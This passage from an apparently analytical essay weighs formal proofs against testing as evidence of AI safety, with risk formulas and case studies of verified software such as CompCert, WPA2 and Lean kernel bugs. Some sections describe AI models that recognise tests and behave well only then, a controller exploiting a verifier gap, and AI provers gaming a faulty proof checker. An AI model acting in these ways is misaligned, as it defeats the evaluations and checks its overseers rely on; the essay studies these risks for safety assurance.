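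The problem continued in 2026. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, that Apollo Research had seen a great deal of such awareness in early testing. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

When a model recognises a test, testers can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in use. How much this weakens the results depends on how often it happens. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, but recognises 20.6 per cent of them and always behaves well in those. The other 794 results still support an upper limit of about 0.38 per cent on its failure rate, instead of 0.3 per cent, if those tests resemble ordinary use. But if the model recognises every test for a serious harm, passing them puts no limit on how often it causes that harm in use. Testers can't be sure which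 case they are in, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Kaur observes that if a model first decides whether it is in a test and then chooses how to behave, all the results depend on that one decision. Running more tests of the same kind then won't help, because a thousand good answers may show only that the model recognised the tests. Red teams that measure their skill on a model that doesn't hide its abilities may likewise overestimate how often they would catch one that does.

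Developers can make their tests more realistic, and they also try to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test.

### What interpretability can contribute

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reports that Anthropic researchers found patterns of internal activity connected with recognising a test, suppressed them and tested the model again. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. This is evidence that its original scores depended partly on recognising the test. The result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the researchers may have only partly suppressed this recognition, and the change may have affected the model in other ways.

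Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods are too imperfect to show that a model is not deceptive. Researchers who find nothing suspicious may have overlooked something. He still considers interpretability a valuable addition to other safeguards.

Even a correct explanation doesn't give a probability of failure without further assumptions. Suppose researchers have found the neurons that track the temperature in the water tank's controller. To calculate the risk of overheating, they would also need to know how often those neurons misread the temperature in real conditions, which requires data about those conditions. They would also need to know whether another part of the network can override the neurons, which requires an explanation of the whole network, or at least a proof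 that the rest of it doesn't matter.

Researchers can bound an interpretability tool's miss rate by testing it as a detector. If it catches all of 300 known cases of deception, the rule of three limits its miss rate to about 1 per cent for cases like those. But researchers usually have to create the known cases by training or instructing a model to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in some other way might look different inside. This bound therefore depends on the same assumptions as any other test result, and the assumption that the cases are representative is especially doubtful. Kaur leaves open how much evidence an interpretability finding can provide and says it would need its own statistical model.

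A method can give a proven bound on the chance of harm and still be far from proving safety. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a lower bound on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact chance of that answer. The method uses patterns inside the model to search for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If it finds two separate harmful answers with probabilities of 3 and 2 in a million, the true chance of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least 5 in a million.

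This limit is valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the internal patterns, because a poor search finds fewer harmful answers. But it is a lower limit, so it can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues describe the usual statistical method for finding an upper limit, which uses random samples. Each limit applies to a single prompt and depends on a classifier or a person to decide which answers are harmful. Some researchers hope to turn explanations of a network into proofs about all its possible answers, but the result would be a guarantee rather than heuristic assurance.

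### A narrower claim for the defenders

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI should claim that heuristic methods give bounds that rest on unproved assumptions and are too loose for rare catastrophes. For common harms, a few hundred well-chosen tests may be enough, so a proof would need some other advantage to justify the effort.

If a regulator allows a 0.1 per cent chance of a national blackout per year, then by the rule of three an AI would have to run the grid for about 3,000 years without a blackout to show that it meets this limit. A developer could simulate those years, but the result would be only as good as the model of the grid, and critics could doubt that model for the same reasons they doubt the world model behind a proof.

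## How much a proof is worth when its assumptions may be false

A regulator who doubts the model behind a bound can still use the bound by including in the risk estimate the probability that the model is wrong. The calculation is the same for proofs and for tests.

Let b be the bound, a the probability that the assumptions behind it hold, and h the chance of failure if they don't. Then

total risk ≤ a × b + (1 − a) × h

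For the water tank, the proved figure b is 0.144 per cent a day. Suppose the builder is 98 per cent sure that the assumptions will hold on a given day, and thinks that if one of them is false, the tank has a 10 per cent chance of overheating that day. The total risk is then about 0.34 per cent, more than twice the proved figure. If the builder buys a relay that sticks a hundred times less often, b falls to 0.00144 per cent, but the total falls only to 0.20 per cent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the 2 per cent chance that an assumption is false, which a better relay can't reduce.

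### Why doubt swamps a very small bound

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

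A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher.

Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for an American collider put the chance of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A number that small hardly matters, because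 the chance that somebody has misunderstood the physics is much larger.

The American collider's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Max Tegmark, later a co-author of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. They corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The formula needs h as well as a because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

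Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. A small doubt makes little difference to an estimate of 10 per cent. Doubt therefore weakens a proof's tiny bound more than the looser bound that a tester can offer.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation, and they think a one in a thousand chance of a slip in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. A proof checker removes nearly all such slips, even from a proof with a million steps, but it can't correct the model. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a nuclear test, Castle Bravo, would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Checking every line of arithmetic would not have caught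 that mistake.

### Model errors that build up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. A footnote in their paper gives a simple way to do it. Suppose engineers have proved that a system meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. The real system should then meet the specification for those n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

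For 1,000 steps, this is about 0.37 if ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 if ε is 0.000001. Our tank's controller takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 hours. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the model stays right for a year, the builder would need an ε below about 2 in a billion per minute.

The figure of 0.37 is a pessimistic limit because it counts every model error as a failure, which means setting h to 1 in the formula above. If a wrong model leads to failure only one time in five, the risk over 1,000 steps is about 13 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

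The footnote doesn't discuss how errors at different steps are related. Multiplying is safe if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one, and the guarantee would always fail.

Many real errors are present from the start. If an installer fits the thermometer in the wrong place, the model is wrong from the first step onward. Deploying a system only briefly reduces the risk of a pump wearing out, but does little about the misplaced thermometer.

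### An invented comparison

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI systems to fly its delivery drones. One has a proof of safety, and the other has flown 3,000 test missions without a crash. By the rule of three, the tests support an upper limit of about 0.001 crashes per mission. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Proved system | Tested system |
|---|---|---|
| Bound if the assumptions hold (b) | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
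| Probability that they hold (a) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a crash if they don't (h) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total risk per mission | 0.010 | 0.021 |

The proved system is safer, as defenders of guarantees would expect. Its bound is a thousand times lower than the tested system's, but its total risk is only about half as high, because nearly all the risk in both columns comes from doubt about the assumptions. The table treats the rule of three's limit as a certain bound, but this hardly matters, because the tested system's total would still be 0.020 even if testing had shown that it never crashes while its assumptions hold.

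Now suppose a person reviews each flight plan and catches 90 per cent of the failures before take-off. With this review, the risk is 0.0010 for the proved system and 0.0021 for the tested one. But if the company drops the review for the proved system because a guarantee seems to make it unnecessary, that system's risk rises to 0.010, almost five times that of the tested system with its review.

The proved system can become the riskier one on average even if most companies keep the review. If many companies fly the proved system and 12 per cent of them stop reviewing, the average risk across those companies is already about as high as with the tested system, provided everyone who flies the tested one keeps the review. How often people drop safeguards in practice can't be derived from the formula and has to be estimated from evidence.

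To state the condition generally, let m be the share of failures that the review misses, here 0.1. The proved system without a review is safer than the tested system with one only if

risk of the proved system < m × risk of the tested system

where both risks are the totals before any review. When both bounds are tiny and h is the same for both systems, this becomes

1 − a (proved) < m × (1 − a (tested))

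The proof can therefore replace the review only if the company thinks the proof's assumptions are less than a tenth as likely to be false as the tests' assumptions. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests' assumptions are false, so it would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the proof's assumptions are true.

The calculation also assumes that the review catches 90 per cent of failures whether or not the proof's assumptions hold. A reviewer who shares the engineers' blind spots would catch fewer of the unexpected failures, so dropping the review would do less harm.

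### Numbers that suit each side

The next table changes a and h for the proved system. The tested system's risk stays at 0.021 without a review and 0.0021 with one.

| a | h | Proved system, no review | Proved system, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
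| 0.95 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |

In the first three rows, the proved system is safer even if the company drops the review only for that system. Defenders have this kind of case in mind, where engineers understand the setting well or a false assumption does little damage. Loose assumptions raise a, and a monitor with a good fallback lowers h.

In the last two rows, the tested system is safer even if both systems keep the review. Critics who have in mind open streets full of unexpected objects expect a to be low. Those who fear an AI that seeks out every gap in the model expect h to be close to 1.

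The last row understates the proof's advantage over testing, because such an AI could presumably find gaps in the tests too. If h is 1 for both systems and there is no review, the risk is 0.05 for the proved system and 0.10 for the tested one, so the proved system is again safer.

Both sides can therefore be right about different systems. Even if they agreed on every number for the proof and the tests, they could still disagree about whether the company will keep the review.

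### Two arguments for the same system

The company could also test the proved system. According to Ord and colleagues, a second argument reduces the doubt left by the first if the two are independent. In the drone example, the proof's assumptions have a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the tests' assumptions have a 10 per cent chance. If these doubts are independent, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false is 0.5 per cent. The total risk with both kinds of evidence is then about 0.001, a tenth of the risk with the proof alone.

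But the doubts are rarely independent. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) mathematically models an assessor who has two arguments, or "legs", for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg is a long run of tests without a failure, which is good evidence only if the program that judges the results (the "oracle") is correct. The other is a proof that the system meets its specification, which helps only if the specification is correct.

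In one example, each leg of the argument alone leaves the assessor with 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if the doubts were independent, the assessor could multiply them and only 1.4 per cent would remain.

The doubt left after both legs depends heavily on whether the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together. In another example, the assessor gives the specification a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The doubt after both legs is 0.02 per cent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong then too. For a self-driving car, engineers who forget kangaroos in the world model may also forget them in the simulator, and the tests will then confirm the proof's mistake.

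Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which passing every test lowers confidence. In one, an assessor who starts out 99.6 per cent confident in the claim is only 66.8 per cent confident after seeing 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor's starting beliefs imply that even a system good enough to meet the target would usually fail about seven times in that many tests, so a perfect record suggests that the oracle is missing failures. In this example, a bad oracle usually goes with a bad specification, which in turn goes with an unreliable system.

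In another case, 10,006 clean tests bring the assessor's confidence to 99.96 per cent, but adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7 per cent. The assessor thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of systems are perfect, so a proof against a correct specification would nearly always fail. The model also includes the pessimistic assumption that every system passes a proof against a wrong specification. A successful proof is then roughly a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct, so it makes the assessor more suspicious of the specification.

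These cases show that such results are possible, but not how common they are. Some of the starting beliefs seem unrealistic, such as near-certainty that the specification is right, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts think this way. They also prove, within their model, that if the claim is that the system never fails, adding clean tests to a successful proof can't lower confidence. Still, an engineer who proves a difficult safety property with surprising ease has reason to check whether the specification is too weak.

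### A tested system with a possibly perfect backup

Engineers can also apply testing and proof to different parts of a system. The British nuclear plant Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

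When a main system has a backup, engineers can't normally multiply the two failure rates to find how often both fail, because the systems tend to share failures. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) instead multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation.

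A main system A and its backup B can fail together only if A fails on that occasion and B is imperfect. At worst, an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect was settled when it was designed, and this doesn't make A any more likely to fail on a given occasion. So if A fails with probability p(A) on each occasion and B is imperfect with probability p(B), the probability that both fail on a given occasion is at most p(A) × p(B).

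This works only if "perfect" means that B never fails in any way that matters for safety. A valid proof isn't enough, because the specification may be wrong. The two numbers must also be the true probabilities, but assessors have only estimates, which may depend on each other. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less too.

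Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C for causes that could defeat both systems at once:

risk ≤ C + (1 − C) × p(A) × p(B)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure rate and 1 in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect. The product of the last two is 1 in 100,000, so adding C gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved A and B to 1 in 10,000 each, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. As with the tank's relay, improving the parts helps little once the shared doubt is larger than the product.

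Shared causes of failure are a practical problem. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel couldn't send commands to the pumps, but the aircraft still rated it the healthier of its two fuel computers. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft ignored its warning because the two fuel computers had not both failed. The same mistake about what counts as a healthy computer had disabled both the main system and its backup.

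Littlewood and Rushby recommend a similar design for aircraft, in which a simple, formally verified monitor watches a complex system. Guaranteed safe AI often has this structure. In the water tank, the neural network is the complex system and the verifier is the possibly perfect monitor. Suppose the network issues a command that would overheat the water on one day in 1,000, and the verifier has a 1 per cent chance of containing a gap. If we ignore shared causes, multiplying these probabilities gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of overheating each day.

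However, a network that learns while the verifier is in place may break one of the conditions. If the verifier has a gap, the network can learn to exploit it, as in the earlier example, when it heated the water while the thermometer read low. It might then try to overheat the water every second day if there is a gap, and almost never if there isn't. The risk could reach 0.5 per cent a day, 500 times the product bound. Engineers could train the network without the verifier and freeze its behaviour before connecting the two, but this gives no protection against an AI that keeps learning in use or can work out for itself where the gap is.

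### Why nobody has a good estimate of a

All these calculations need a value for a, and nobody has a good one for an AI world model.

If a guarantee needs all of its assumptions to hold, the doubts about each can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this the "sum of doubts" rule. With four assumptions and 1 per cent doubt about each, a is at least 96 per cent. An engineer who was 99.9 per cent sure of each of a world model's 200 assumptions could be certain only that a is at least 80 per cent. The rule is very cautious, and Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use because it leaves too little confidence in any large argument. A better estimate requires knowing how the assumptions are related. Neither calculation includes assumptions that nobody has noticed.

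For ordinary software, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* describes a way to use the record of earlier, similar programs to estimate the chance that a program is perfect. Even for such software, Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, and that they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

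A world model for an advanced AI has fewer useful precedents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may have to use machine learning to model very complex settings, and that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. They expect powerful AI to create new situations, so a model's past accuracy may be a poor guide to its future accuracy. They also doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and readably. A looser model of people would raise a, but it would be less useful.

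Testing has the same problem with *a*, the probability that its assumptions are true. The drone example put this at 90 per cent for the tests, but that figure could be far too high for an AI that can tell when it is being tested.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a choice is unavoidable, there is no alternative to using experts' imprecise and contested probabilities. But precise numbers can hide weak judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold. Words can mislead too, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A range for *a*, with reasons for both ends, would at least show how much of the risk estimate depends on judgement.

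A regulator can also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk to the smallest acceptable value of a. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, asking how small the doubts about its safety report would have to be. If the limit is the earlier 0.1 per cent chance of a national blackout per year, and a false assumption would cause one with a probability of 20 per cent, then a must be at least 99.5 per cent, even if b is practically zero. To show this from experience alone, the developer would need about 600 comparable world models, each used for a year without a false assumption, and no such record exists.

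## Where verified software failed and where tested software failed

Nobody has recorded how often world models for AI turn out to be wrong, but there is a record of how well proofs about ordinary software have held up. Programmers have released verified programs, and other people have then tried to break them with tests. A failure in a verified program has four possible sources: a mistake in the proof, a specification that describes the wrong behavior, an inaccurate model of the program's surroundings, or a defect in the trusted base.

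### Random programs for eleven compilers

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler may crash, or it may silently produce a program that gives wrong results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for such faults with a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. The testers didn't need to know the right answer, but every test program had to have exactly one correct meaning, so the tool had to avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

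Over three years, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. One version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, shipped with Ubuntu Linux and translated a five-line function as if 1 were greater than 255. The team concluded that fixed test suites, the usual way to test compilers, are inadequate.

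One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, was verified. The proof didn't cover its front end, the part that reads the source program, and the testers found six wrong-code bugs there. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject any larger number, and it did. The testers also found a handful of crashes.

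The other ten compilers all had bugs in the middle end, which rearranges a program to make it run faster, but CompCert had none there. Its main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to more of that code. By early 2011 the team could no longer find a random program that made the development version produce wrong code, despite spending about six years of processor time on the search.

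Testing also greatly improved the conventional compilers. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM, another free compiler. Version 1.9 produced wrong code for about 0.2 per cent of them and version 2.8 for only 0.0002 per cent, though the rate rose to 7.5 per cent in version 2.4. LLVM's developers had been fixing bugs found with the same program generator, so version 2.8's error rate may be higher on other kinds of programs.

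The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers differ so much internally that their developers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, by contrast, often failed together.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system is a group of servers that work together, often by keeping copies of the same data. The servers follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to stay consistent even when some of them crash or messages go missing. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code,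 used a fuzzer to disrupt the network and disks, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

They found 16 bugs:

| Place of the fault | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disks | 11 | A server could lose data if it crashed while replacing its saved copy |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
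| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the software's environment. Verdi's developers assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. They were right about the proof, but the program came with a network connection that lacked those properties.

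One of the 11 bugs is harder to classify. A function that a tool had generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed while bringing a server up to date after it had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover running out of memory. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the surrounding runtime, but a user would have seen verified code crash.

The specification bug in the table involved a feature that the proof didn't cover. IronFleet's program discarded repeated requests, as most users would expect. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. The gap would not have affected anyone using the released program, but a later programmer could have broken the feature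 without any warning from the verifier.

The build tool's fault was more alarming because it could make the verifier approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The fault was in the code that read the prover's messages. The researchers found no critical fault in the parts of the verifiers that reason about proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues also found no bugs in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, in more than eight months of searching. For comparison, they looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and because the researchers relied on other people's reports instead of searching those systems themselves.

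Those 12 bugs were only about 2 per cent of the 555 in the sample. Storage and management tools accounted for 390, and the prototypes had few such features. The proofs seem to have prevented a kind of bug that experienced teams still produce, but they did not cover most of what goes wrong in a large system.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on encryption keys. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this handshake was secure in WPA2, then a new security standard. Others had proved that the encryption itself was secure under certain conditions. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could still break WPA2's protection without guessing the password.

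The proof contained no known mistake, but its model left out a behaviour that mattered. According to the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the proof "seems to be correct", but apparently nobody had looked closely at how the handshake and the encryption work together. The standard made this harder because it did not formally describe the steps a device goes through during the handshake, so programmers had to piece them together from fragments scattered through the document.

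The blog post's author thinks nobody analysed the combination because the number of cases grows exponentially. A commenter who verifies software disagreed, saying that combining such proofs isn't hard and that the standards body would have exposed the bug by requiring a proof before approving the protocol. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) lends the blog post's author some support. It describes a standard of more than 3,000 pages whose mechanisms interact so subtly that there is little hope of analysing them one at a time.

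Informal reasoning did no better than the incomplete proof. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work. The standards body adopted a slightly different one. A year later, the two researchers found ways around both their own countermeasures and the adopted one. They proposed new ones and called for a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built a model of WPA2 and first showed that the known attacks succeed in it when they leave out the countermeasures. A model in which the attacks can't happen can't show whether a countermeasure prevents them. They then proved that certain countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. Their proof covers only the design of WPA2, so a manufacturer can still introduce a fault when programming a device.

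### A verified compression library

The zlib library compresses data and restores it. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a new version, lean-zip, in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Its main theorem is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April experiment in which an AI agent, Claude, was set to attack lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 test runs, and wrote 48 files modelled on past attacks against zlib.

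The verified code had no memory errors. Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, had an overflow bug, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when the author wrote. The other fault, in the code that reads ZIP archives, let a small malicious file crash the program. Nobody had proved anything about that code.

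The 105 million clean runs are best read as a long, intensive search that found no memory errors. The rule of three would limit the rate of such errors to about 3 in 100 million, but it assumes that the runs are independent and randomly sampled from ordinary use, and a fuzzer's runs are neither.

The theorem only partly explains the result, because it does not cover memory. Lean's design prevents most memory errors, so an unverified program in the same language might have done as well. The theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it. Other evidence rules this out for lean-zip, which has further proofs about the compression format and, according to Lean's developers, passed zlib's test suite.

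### False proofs that Lean accepted

A small program called the kernel checks every proof in Lean. If the kernel accepts a proof of a false statement, someone can use that statement to prove anything. In the summer of 2026, several people, most of them working with AI models, found ways to make the kernel accept such a proof.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Independent kernels also exist, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. The table lists six of the faults that the developers repaired and the checkers that were safe from each.

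| Repair released | Place of the fault | Checkers not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | comparator |
| 28 July | Kernel | nanoda |
| 10 August | Kernel | nanoda |
| 14 September | Kernel | nanoda |
| 14 September | Kernel | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | Runtime | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe its practical effect as small, because an attacker who could use it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

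The next fault was more serious because it also affected comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the fault. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they had a repair ready within an hour. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, nanoda did not have this fault. But nanoda had recently had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

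The developers then searched the kernel for related problems. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list another fault that affected users of comparator, two that did not, and several precautionary changes.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the three September faults with the company's internal models and reported them. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three require deliberately constructed input. They matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a team that checks only its own work.

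Also in September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, its researchers found a function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. They used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits stresses that Lean's kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have shown this. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

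Of the faults in this record, only the kernel faults affected proof checking itself. They pose little risk to a mathematician who writes an honest proof, but supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope that AI systems will write most of the proofs. If developers reward an AI for every proof that passes the checker, the AI may learn to exploit a fault in the checker, as the water tank's controller learned to exploit its thermometer. People who rely on AI-written proofs should treat them all as coming from an untrusted source.

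Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a proof. But trusting Lean's standard kernel, which people use every day, also means trusting its runtime and a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's September release stopped accepting older versions of that library because their bugs could occasionally lead Lean to wrong results.

Comparing several kernels helps, because a fault in one often shows up as a disagreement with another. But both the standard kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof in the table's fifth row. The developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it, but since lean4lean is written in Lean, it presumably shared the runtime fault in the sixth row. A proof that passes all three kernels is much safer than one that passes only one, but the kernels can still fail together, like Littlewood and Rushby's main system and backup.

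### What each side can claim

Defenders of guarantees can claim verified code has had fewer faults of the kind the proofs ruled out. Their best evidence is CompCert, because researchers ran the same random programs through all the compilers. The distributed systems are weaker evidence, since Fonseca and colleagues studied the verified and unverified ones by different methods. The compression library is weaker still, because no one tried the same attack on an unverified program.

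Fonseca and colleagues also explain why proof should help. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. For a verified component to fail in a way the proof was meant to exclude, it must have a programming mistake, and the specification or verifier must also have a mistake that happens to hide it.

Critics can claim that the remaining faults were mostly in the assumptions, only some of which were written down. Testing or a close reading of the code exposed the failures, so the record does not justify stopping testing after a proof.

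Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified distributed systems suggests that testers can use a proof to decide where to look for bugs. The 16 bugs were in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers wrote tests for these parts alone, and the tests detect 13 of the bugs. But they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so this result doesn't show how many new ones the tests would catch.

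None of these studies settles which method produces the most reliable software from the same resources. Jones (2017) raised that question in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, where he objected that the fair comparison is between verified systems and systems checked by other techniques. The grid operator choosing between proof and testing has the same question.

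According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. A rival team could have done a lot of testing with that extra time. But the effort needed for proofs is falling fast. The blog's author wrote a file decompression program and had AI models prove four properties of one of its main tables. Several models could do this in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a 20-dollar monthly subscription. The author suspects larger systems may be harder, and an attempt to verify hand-optimised machine code didn't get beyond tiny functions.

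### Programs with a written specification

All these programs had unusually clear tasks. The compilers had a standard for C, the distributed systems followed published protocols, and ImperialViolet's decompressor followed a written standard that included sample outputs. Lean's kernel has the precise task of rejecting every invalid proof. The developers could still leave something out, as IronFleet's did with repeated requests, but people could agree fairly quickly on what each program was supposed to do. Certified neural networks, which are more similar to today's AI systems, also come with proofs of narrow, precisely stated properties, but no document comparable to the C standard defines harm to a human.

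Software faults are also unusually easy to find and repair. A fuzzer can try a hundred million inputs in a night without hurting anyone. After Lean's developers repair the kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version and see which ones fail. An engineer who discovers that a world model omitted something can't rerun the past year on the power grid, and a blackout may have been what revealed the omission.

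The biggest difference between the distributed systems and an AI that runs a power grid is how much of the system touches the outside world. In the distributed systems, a few hundred lines of code connected tens of thousands of lines to a network and some disks, and most of the bugs were in that connecting code. A guarantee about the AI would depend on assumptions about weather, equipment, customers and attackers. If most of its faults are also where the proof relies on assumptions about the outside world, there will be many more places to look for them.

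## Proved and tested robustness in neural networks

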